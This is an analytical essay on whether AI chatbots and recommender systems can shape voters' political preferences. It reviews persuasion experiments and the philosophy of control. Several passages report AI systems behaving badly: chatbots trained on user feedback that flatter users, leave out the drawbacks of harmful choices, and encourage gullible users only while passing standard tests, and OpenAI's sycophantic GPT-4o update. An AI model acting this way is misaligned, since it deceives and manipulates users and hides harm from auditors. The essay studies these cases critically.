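Users of Meta's chatbot can put a "love" reaction, a heart, on a reply, and they do so about once in a thousand messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained one model to predict which replies would receive a heart, and then trained the chatbot to produce replies that this model scored highly, while also rewarding helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them. Its tone became more cheerful and its helpfulness score fell. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8 percent of its replies, up from 0.7 percent, though no engineer had asked for this. Sometimes it did so in the middle of a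 conversation, apparently because users often leave a heart when they are about to go.

The prediction model may matter more for politics than the hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts, so engineers could roughly predict users' reactions before a release. A campaign can't see how people vote, but it might train a similar model on voters' survey answers.

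Meta trained its character chatbots more heavily for engagement. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging, but also used signals such as whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. In week-long tests, seven of eight new versions increased use, and the best raised the depth of engagement by 19.4 percent. Rewarding a chatbot when the user replies within ten minutes is unlikely to train it to change someone's tastes over months. But a developer that keeps whichever version does best over a week will also favour versions that bring users back by changing what they want, if the change happens within that week.

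Neither Meta team measured whether users came to want anything different. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for manipulation more directly, but with simulated users. They trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models playing the users. When the simulated users asked about politics, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with their opinions, however extreme. In another setting, where users were wondering whether to do something harmful, such as take up smoking, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. It learned this because the simulated users enjoyed the harmful choice and rated later replies more highly, a set-up that Williams and colleagues called unrealistic.

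The most worrying result came from simulated conversations resembling therapy. Only 2 percent of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, and their background notes contained signs that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The system learned to encourage those users in behaviour such as drug use while giving everyone else ordinary advice. After this training, it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. If a political chatbot behaved like this, an auditor posing as a typical voter might find nothing wrong.

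These behaviours appeared when training optimised for outcomes only one or two turns ahead. Training with up to ten turns was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. A long horizon, as in the clicks example, can therefore lead a system to influence its users, but it isn't necessary, because a reply that wins approval by flattery or by leaving something out is rewarded immediately.

Real users soon encountered a milder form of this. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as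 an additional reward signal. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update had passed OpenAI's tests, but none of them specifically checked for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. This resembles the residents' vote on whether to let the chatbot company keep discussing politics, because OpenAI relied partly on users' approval when it decided to release a system that had learned to win approval.

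OpenAI reported no measurements of whether anyone's views changed during those few days. Sycophancy also fits the argument from fabricated preferences poorly, because a sycophantic system mostly tells people that they are right. If the chatbot agrees with Ana about hospitals and with Tomas about taxes, both may become more certain and less willing to listen, which is bad for the city. But neither will have changed sides, and nobody will have chosen the result.

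### A slant in a tool people use for something else

People who ask a chatbot about a tax know they are discussing politics, but a writing assistant can affect their views while they are trying to finish a paragraph. Jakesch and colleagues called this "latent persuasion" and tested it on 1,506 American adults, who had to write at least five sentences in reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had a slanted assistant that suggested a continuation in grey whenever they paused, which they could accept a word at a time.

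People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as people who wrote without one to argue that social media is good for society. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of them said it was good, compared with 35 percent of the unaided writers. An assistant critical of social media shifted answers by a similar amount in the other direction.

Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences themselves and accepted only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant. Those who spent four to six minutes on the task still wrote posts that favored the assistant's position, though less strongly than those who hurried did.

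New arguments don't seem to be the whole explanation either. If the assistant had been convincing people as they wrote, their posts should have moved gradually towards its side, but the difference was there from the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues suggested that people may partly work out what they think from what they find themselves writing, though their experiment could not establish the mechanism. Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who probably disagreed with the assistant, 30 percent said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 10 percent of those who probably agreed with it.

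*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. Suggestions moved attitudes more when they appeared in the writing assistant than when people read them as plain text, which supports the idea that writing the words matters. But according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, even participants who used none of the suggested text moved towards the assistant's position on questions such as the death penalty, so seeing the suggestions must have been enough to influence them. Warning people about the bias, before or afterwards, did not reduce the effect.

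Unlike the simulations, these experiments involved real people, but they measured attitudes, which can change even if what people want stays the same. Jakesch and colleagues also chose a topic they expected few people to have firm views on, deliberately made the slant strong, and asked their question in the same sitting. Ana's opinion of a tax she has to pay might be harder to change.

Outside a laboratory, the slant might be an accident. Jakesch and colleagues noted that a model can favour some opinions without its developers knowing, and that its users then pass those opinions on to whoever reads what they write. If the assistant in most residents' email favoured lower taxes, the hospital tax could lose some votes without anyone planning it. The residents would have been influenced, but premise 2 would not apply unless someone noticed the slant and could adjust it to get the result they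 wanted.

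## How much do AI systems change political views in experiments and in everyday use?

When researchers pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, a single conversation often moves their views by about ten points on a 100-point scale. People's views hardly move when a chatbot instead works its arguments into answers to their everyday questions. This difference matters a great deal for premise 3, because anyone who wanted to decide votes by changing voters' preferences would have to do it in everyday life.

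Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers assign recruited participants to a message or a conversation and then ask for their views. Field experiments, which randomly assign people during ordinary use or a real campaign, are rarer and harder to run.

### One conversation with a chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the average conversation took nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, people who talked to a March 2025 version of GPT-4o ended up 11.8 points closer to the model's side on average.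 For xAI's Grok-3, the figure was 9.1 points.

A ten-point shift doesn't mean that one person in ten changes sides. If Tomas's support for the hospital tax rises from 25 to 35, he still votes no. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, compared the effect to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, chatting with the barman, and leaving lukewarm about it but still preferring white wine.

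Of the instructions the researchers tried, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.43 points. That is some evidence against the fear that a chatbot would persuade Ana by finding out about her father's death, but the models in the study had only a short statement of the person's opinion and some details such as age and party.

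Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the kind of constant adjustment that premise 2 seems to need. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two freely downloadable models from Meta, and made the smaller one about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the most persuasive model in these experiments moved people who initially disagreed with it by 25 points.

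A conversation was between 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor making it interactive was clearly more persuasive than sending a generic one.

There is less evidence on speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that, in a test with more than 3,800 Americans, conversations with the model's voice had 65 percent of the effect of conversations with a human. It puts the effect a week after the AI conversations at 0.8 percent. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes a later experiment in which GPT-4o telephoned about 4,300 Americans and argued for two or three minutes against their views on either defence spending or aid to the poor. On average, people's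 answers moved towards the AI's side, more so on defence. Male and female voices worked about equally well.

### Voters during election campaigns

David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues ran similar conversations during three national election campaigns. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron reported that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger shift was about four times the measured effect of traditional advertisements in 2016 and 2020.

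Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about ten points. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that, according to Rand, about one in ten people in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States said they had changed their voting intention. Nobody checked how they later voted. The press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign. The chatbots in this experiment persuaded people despite the warning, but a warned voter at home can close the window.

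Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came when 500 people discussed a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelics in Massachusetts. Many voters had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump. If so, referendums may be easier to influence than presidential elections, which is worrying for Ana's city. But Schumpeter would have expected people to hold firmer views on a local tax they have to pay, and the campaign experiments did not include one.

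### AI systems against expert humans

A large effect is less alarming if any competent canvasser can match it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including debaters, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They could win up to £1,000, and they chose the issues.

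| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI systems | Instructions to supply information | 13 to 14 |

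The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

The AI systems won mostly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. An AI system limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that the AI systems used an old form of influence at a much higher speed. The comparison also took place in text, the AI systems' usual medium, whereas canvassers normally work face to face and may lose some of their skill when typing.

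In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

### Signing a petition

Voting is an action, so experiments on attitudes may miss something important. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which chatbots asked participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation. The persuasive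 conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations about something neutral.

How much a version of the chatbot increased support for a petition was unrelated to how much it increased signing. Packing the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but won signatures mainly from people who did.

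That makes the petition results weaker evidence for the argument than they first appear. If Ana already supports a petition and a chatbot gets her to sign it, the chatbot has not fabricated her preference. An AI system might still swing the vote on the hospital tax by getting only the tax's opponents to the polls. That would be a problem for equality, but the votes would express preferences people already had. The experiments did not test turnout, and signing a petition takes very little effort, while giving away part of a bonus costs very little money.

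### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. News Central TV reports that one-third of the effect remained for the conversations about the US presidential election.

In the comparison with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, in most cases after about ten. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

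Some people do seem to have changed their minds, because politeness towards the researchers can't easily explain the small effect that remained after ten months. But most of the effect had faded by then. A campaign could avoid this problem by holding its conversations in the last few days before a vote. Someone who wanted to control vote after vote would have to get people's attention and persuade them again each time.

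### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how a chatbot company might influence the political views of users who had come for help with something else.

They built an assistant with features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only in passing and when it fit naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant. At the end, one of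 these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in survey experiments.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, and here it was about 1.4 points on a five-point scale. The stealth effect was therefore about 0.05 of a point, as if one person in twenty had moved one step, say from "neutral" to "agree", and nobody else had moved. The open conversation moved attitudes by about half a point, as if every second person had moved one step.

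On the single question of whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points in the share of supporters. The 1-point effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and even the 0.034 figure is only just statistically significant.

This is partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. After five weeks, it had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 percent of the stealth group still never encountered the subject. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of that group's conversations, although the researchers had chosen the topic because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money.

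The arguments also had little effect on the people who received them. For people who received at least one because of the hidden instructions, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier use suggested more openings for such arguments received more than twice as many as those with the fewest openings, but their views changed no more. The weekly surveys showed no build-up in the effect over time.

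The stealth conversations may have been less persuasive because they included less about basic income. A typical stealth conversation had 54 words in sentences on the subject, compared with 212 in a typical open one. If AI systems persuade people mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly, a system that has to stay unnoticed loses most of its advantage.

Although this chatbot was restrained, people in the stealth group were slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it any less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

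Similar instructions had shifted attitudes in an earlier test on the same platform, so the hidden instructions were not simply badly written. In that test, the researchers paid users to discuss social media and gave some of them a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.101 three weeks later. The slanted writing assistants that Jakesch and colleagues tested had the same advantage of a set topic, because participants had to write about the issue on which the assistant was slanted.

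### Ranked social media feeds

A recommender system always has a chance to influence people, because it chooses what they see. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. Costa, writing for Bocconi University, reports that their political attitudes did not measurably change.

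Other experiments also found little effect. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that substantially cut what users saw from people and pages on their own political side. It did not find that such content polarised users. On YouTube, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* found similarly limited effects from slanted recommendations about gun policy and the minimum wage.

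But switching off a ranking system does not undo any effects it has already had on its users. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the ranked feed on and off for users of X, formerly Twitter. In 2023 they randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users to the ranked or newest-first feed for seven weeks. Some people in each group had previously used the other feed.

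Turning the ranking on made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Turning it off had no comparable effect, likely because the ranking had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off.

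The X experiment is probably the best evidence that an AI system can change political opinions in ordinary use without a persuasive conversation. It also makes the Meta result less reassuring, because nearly all of the Meta users had presumably had ranked feeds for years. The X experiment shows that the ranking had this effect, but not that anyone designed it to. Experiments that change a few thousand feeds also can't measure every effect of ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that a ranking system may also affect what people post, which would change what everyone else sees.

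### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign that doesn't own a platform has to pay for people's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to include that cost. They first ran a survey experiment with 5,198 Americans on whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some participants talked to a chatbot, some watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining his support, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that remained a month later. In a second experiment, on three issues, a newer chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

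These results are less impressive than Rand's comparison with advertisements would suggest. Part of the difference may be that Chen and colleagues used Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, with instructions that emphasized listening and building rapport over supplying facts.

Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about five cents to run the model. If a conversation produces a lasting five-point increase in support, a campaign needs 20 conversations to gain one supporter, at a cost of about $74. Offering people $1 to talk lowered the cost per supporter to $53, and recruiting through a survey company lowered it to $48. They put the cost of persuading a voter with ordinary video advertisements at $100.

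That comparison strongly favours the chatbot because it assumes that a conversation works as well in real life as in a survey, but that an advertisement has only 1 percent of its survey effect. Chen and colleagues had asked 12 experts how much of that effect advertisements keep in real life. The lowest answer was 1 percent, and the median was 14 percent. At 14 percent, an advertisement that costs five cents to show would persuade 0.7 percent of viewers, at a cost of about $7 per persuaded voter.

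Getting many people into such conversations is also difficult. The advertisement offering $1 reached 8,253 people but led to only 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages, or less than 1 percent of those reached. If opponents of the hospital tax showed the same advertisement to 100,000 voters, they could expect about 880 such conversations. If each conversation shifted support by five percentage points on average, they would gain about 44 votes.

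### Attention as the bottleneck

Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, calls being persuasive the "easy" part and says it is harder to get someone's attention or change a view they already hold. Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the experiments test persuasion in "easy-mode", because participants volunteer for long conversations full of information, probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source. A canvasser, by contrast, has little time to get someone's attention.

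CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that campaigns used to text voters before the US midterm elections in November 2026. The chatbots draw on material the campaign has approved and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who used one, called himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening.

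Tadepalli cited a campaign in which only 1.7 percent of the voters it texted replied to the chatbot, and 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters texted, 1,700 replied. Even if the chatbot had changed the votes of one in ten of them, as in the most striking result from Canada and Poland, it would have gained 170 votes.

Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. About 90 percent of that was Republican money, yet Democrats did about four points better in key races than polls had predicted. Tadepalli took this as a sign that the advertisements had not worked. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Voters also can't converse with an advertisement as they can with a chatbot, so the advertisements'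 failure would be little evidence of how well chatbots persuade.

Tadepalli's other example was foreign propaganda. OpenAI described five covert operations in its first report on those that used its models, and none had gained a real audience. Some had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. But OpenAI could report only the operations it had found, and a successful one would presumably try hard to stay hidden.

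### How far the field evidence goes

Someone who already runs a popular chatbot faces a different attention problem. The owners in Ana's city do not have to advertise, because residents use their chatbot every day. They still need an opening to talk about the tax, which is the problem Velez and colleagues measured.

Their result is the best available evidence on such owners, but it covers only one issue over eight weeks. They expected stealth to work even less well on an issue that divides the parties or in a prominent election. However, they told their chatbot to be discreet and did not train it to persuade. A company could train its chatbot to persuade and let it be less discreet, though users and outside auditors would then be more likely to notice. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, and they had used the assistant for only a month before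 the persuasion began. It is unknown whether years of trust in one assistant would make a difference.

Chatbots may also get more openings to influence political views. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for advice on how to vote. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, policy or social issues more broadly. If more people start asking a chatbot which way to vote, its owners could give them the long, detailed answers that work so well in survey experiments, without needing to hide a few words about the hospital tax in an answer about household budgets. But Velez and colleagues suspected that the people who raise politics are the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade.

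The effects found so far could decide a close vote, but the evidence does not yet show that anyone can reliably produce a majority this way.

### Did anyone come to want something different?

Almost all these studies measured attitudes, usually support for a policy or candidate, so their figures don't separate changes in what people believed from changes in what they wanted. The role of facts suggests that much of the effect came from changed beliefs. According to Waldron, the election chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In the comparison with expert humans, people who talked to the slowed-down AI said that they had learnt less and heard weaker arguments, and their views changed less. This doesn't prove that people's wants stayed the same, but it fits better with a change in what they thought a policy would do than with a change in what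 they cared about.

Few of the studies looked for anything deeper. Gauthier and colleagues asked X users which party they identified with and found no detectable effect, even though opinions on current issues had shifted. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggested that political identities may take much longer to change than an experiment of several weeks allows. Party identity is also different from a value. To find out whether a chatbot had made Ana care less about hospitals, researchers would need to ask her what she was willing to give up for them, both before the conversations and long after. They would also need to check that her beliefs about the tax had not changed.

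## Is influencing a preference the same as controlling it?

A natural reply to the argument from fabricated preferences is that AI systems may influence what people want, but premise 2 requires someone who controls it. Political campaigns also influence voters, and nobody concludes that the winning campaign governs in place of the people. Ingham defended a reply of this kind against Schumpeter. He held that the people can rule even if manipulators helped to form their opinions, provided that policy follows those opinions and nobody has "dominating control" over them.

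Answering this question requires a way to tell influence from control. Suppose the owners of the chatbot in Ana's city want the hospital tax to fail, and it does. What would show that they controlled the vote?

### Luck and control

Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, describes a baseball player called Frankie who has never hit a home run. Frankie shuts his eyes, tells himself to believe, swings hard, and sends the ball over the fence. He intended to hit a home run, and his swing caused one, but he was not in control. If the ball had come in an inch higher or a little faster, he would probably have missed.

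Shepherd therefore measures control by how often someone succeeds when they try to carry out the same intention across many varied circumstances. A darts player who hits the bullseye in 11 cases out of 100 and lands within five inches of it in 82 has a little control over hitting the bullseye and a lot over landing near it.

Control comes in degrees, and how much control we attribute to someone depends on which circumstances we consider. For the hospital tax, we should consider cases where the tax starts out popular, its supporters fight back hard, or the owners want it to pass. If the owners could defeat the tax but never get it passed, they may only be reinforcing what voters were already inclined to do.

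This helps explain why honest argument gives a persuader so little control. A canvasser who sticks to what the measure says can cite the clause about roads only if it exists. One willing to invent the clause, or to mention only the convenient facts, is much freer to choose the result.

Limited evidence suggests that a chatbot's power to change a preference can depend on which way it pushes and how openly it does so. The stealth chatbot that Velez and colleagues built moved opponents of universal basic income towards the policy by 0.057 standard deviations but moved supporters away from it by only 0.022, probably in part because arguments for the policy fitted more naturally into other conversations. In the single open conversation, supporters moved more than opponents, by 0.42 compared with 0.22. These comparisons were exploratory, and the stealth effects were tiny.

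### From threats to reasons

Shepherd's measure applies to any kind of control, including control over a dart. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, discuss control over another person's decision. They wrote about medicine, where a patient's consent is supposed to be free of such control, and they placed influences on a range from controlling to noncontrolling.

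Coercion is at the controlling end, and persuasion by reasons is at the other. As *Beyond Autonomy* (Bloche, 1996) explains their definition, coercion requires that someone intend to influence a person by presenting a severe threat that is both credible and irresistible. Manipulation covers the wide range between coercion and persuasion, and includes lying, slanted framing and changing the options a person has. The employer who threatens to dismiss Ana is at or near the controlling end, and the canvasser who shows her a real clause is at the other. The canvasser who invents the clause is somewhere in the middle.

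Bloche pointed out that on Faden and Beauchamp's account, only a purposeful agent can control anyone. Illness and poverty therefore don't control a patient, even though they may leave the patient with hardly any choice. Bloche thought this rule was useful because without it, the fear that comes with serious illness might count as coercion, and many patients could never give valid consent. By the same rule, a recommender system that shifts users' politics while optimizing for clicks does not control them unless somebody intends the shift or the system itself counts as an agent with purposes.

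Advice can also be hard to classify as influence or control. Doctors can normally recommend a treatment without anyone thinking they control the patient's decision. But according to Bloche, genetic counsellors have generally avoided giving an opinion on whether their patients should have children since the early 1970s. Some critics also thought that advising women with HIV against pregnancy was inherently coercive, because the counsellor and the patient were so unequal. If dependence can make advice controlling, someone who asks the same chatbot about rashes, rent and politics is more exposed to control than someone who talks to a canvasser in the street.

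### Could Ana have resisted?

Faden and Beauchamp placed an influence on the range by asking how easily the person could resist it. That varies from person to person, so for public policy they proposed asking about the average person. Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, tried to define easy resistance more precisely. For Ana to resist easily, she must be able to notice the pressure and stop herself from going along with it. The influence must not seriously weaken either ability, and stress, fatigue or lack of time must not have already done so.

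Saghai's example of an influence that fails the test is a television advertisement for a medicine. A monotonous voice reads out the side effects while the screen shows butterflies and happy people. Viewers can resist it, but not easily. Misleading information also tends to fail the test, because people lower their guard with a source they expect to be truthful. This is a reason to worry about misleading information from a chatbot that has otherwise been accurate.

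The test works best for people who already have a view. If Tomas has opposed the tax for years, he will probably notice when his chatbot keeps praising it. Someone with no opinion has no view that the pressure could conflict with, so it makes little sense to ask whether they could have resisted if they had not wanted to go along. Saghai accepted that the test does not apply when an influence creates a preference from nothing, and thought such influences might fall in the middle of the range. If Bartels was even partly right about how unsettled people's policy opinions are, many voters have no prior view to test against.

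How hard an influence is to resist is also an unreliable guide to whether it is legitimate. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* compares two ways of getting someone's sofa. A person who badly needs money would find it very hard to turn down an offer of a million pounds, but their consent to the sale would be valid. They might find it easier to resist a threat of a beating, but if they gave in, the sale would not be voluntary. A person may likewise find an excellent argument very hard to resist without being wronged by it.

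A more serious limitation for the argument from fabricated preferences is that a measure of how much control someone has over Ana may reveal very little about how much they have over a hundred thousand people like her. A predictable number of people can give in to something they are perfectly able to resist. Almost any shopper could walk past the sweets at a supermarket checkout, but the supermarket can count on selling some every day.

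### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's rivals

Economists had a version of this dispute about advertising. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that in rich countries production creates many of the wants that it then satisfies. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons come by themselves, we should applaud his effort to find the goods. But if he cultivated the demons, and satisfying them only stirs them up, Galbraith thought the man might wonder whether the answer was "more goods or fewer demons".

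A vote could have the same defect. If the chatbot's owners create the demand for a tax cut and then supply one, the fact that voters got what they wanted is a poor defence of the result.

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, answered Galbraith that almost all wants come from other people, including a taste for Jane Austen, and are none the worse for it. He also argued that producers together shape people's tastes, but no single producer decides what those tastes will be. Galbraith had written that wants depend on production, or are its fruits, and Hayek thought this wording suggested, without actually claiming, that producers determine what people want. Every producer tries to do this, but its success depends on what all the others do and on many other influences, and the consumer still chooses between the offers.

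Later work on advertising gives Hayek some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites Michael Phillips, who assembled a large body of evidence in 1997 and concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its power.

Hayek conceded, however, that if a producer really could determine what consumers will want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". His answer therefore depends on producers having rivals, and it might fail in a city where one system advises nearly everyone.

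### When one system advises most people

Hayek had a second reply to roughly this case. He thought that even if each consumer heard from only one producer, the example of other people would soon outweigh the producer's efforts. That is plausible if Ana's neighbours listen to somebody else. But if they all use the same chatbot as she does, they may pass its slant back to her, and she would take their agreement as independent confirmation. People also learn less from example in politics than in shopping. Ana can see that her neighbour's silk shirt has fallen apart, but, as Schumpeter observed, the public usually can't try out a major political decision.

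Ingham used a story about an autocrat and an adviser to show what such dependence could do. If the adviser can convince the autocrat of anything about how a policy will affect unemployment, the autocrat still controls policy, because whatever he decides will happen. But he has lost control over unemployment, which he was trying to affect. If the adviser can get the autocrat to want any policy at all, the adviser controls policy *through* the autocrat. Ingham noted that Aristotle had described demagogues in a similar way, saying that the people had power over everything and the demagogues had power over the people's opinion.

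Both versions can happen to voters. If the chatbot misleads Ana about where the money will go, she still helps decide whether there is a tax, but not whether the hospitals get any money. The second version is premise 2. Ingham saw no reason to expect it where politics is genuinely competitive, and warned against inferring it merely because people follow their leaders. A voter who changes her mind when she learns that her party opposes a policy may be treating the party's position as useful information, which is rational.

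*Media Power* (Prat, 2015), written before chatbots were common, proposed a way to judge how competitive the supply of political information has to be. In the measure's simplest form, as an article published by the World Economic Forum explains, someone who uses four news sources gives a quarter of their attention to each, and someone who uses one gives it all of their attention. The measure then assumes the worst case, in which an owner's only goal is to help one party and the audience believes what it is told. The result is therefore an upper limit on the owner's power, not an estimate of what owners do.

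Even so, using data from 2000 to 2012, Prat could not rule out that each of the three largest American media groups could swing most presidential elections. Kennedy and Prat (2019) later applied the method to other countries. Columbia Business School reports that in all 36 countries they examined, at least one organisation had 8 percent or more of people's attention. If a quarter of voters are naive, that is enough to move 1 percent of the vote from one side to the other, changing the gap between them by two points.

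A chatbot that residents consulted before any other source could easily have more than 8 percent of their attention. Its owners would then have more potential power than many broadcasters, but far less than Ingham's adviser as long as residents also watched television and talked with their relatives.

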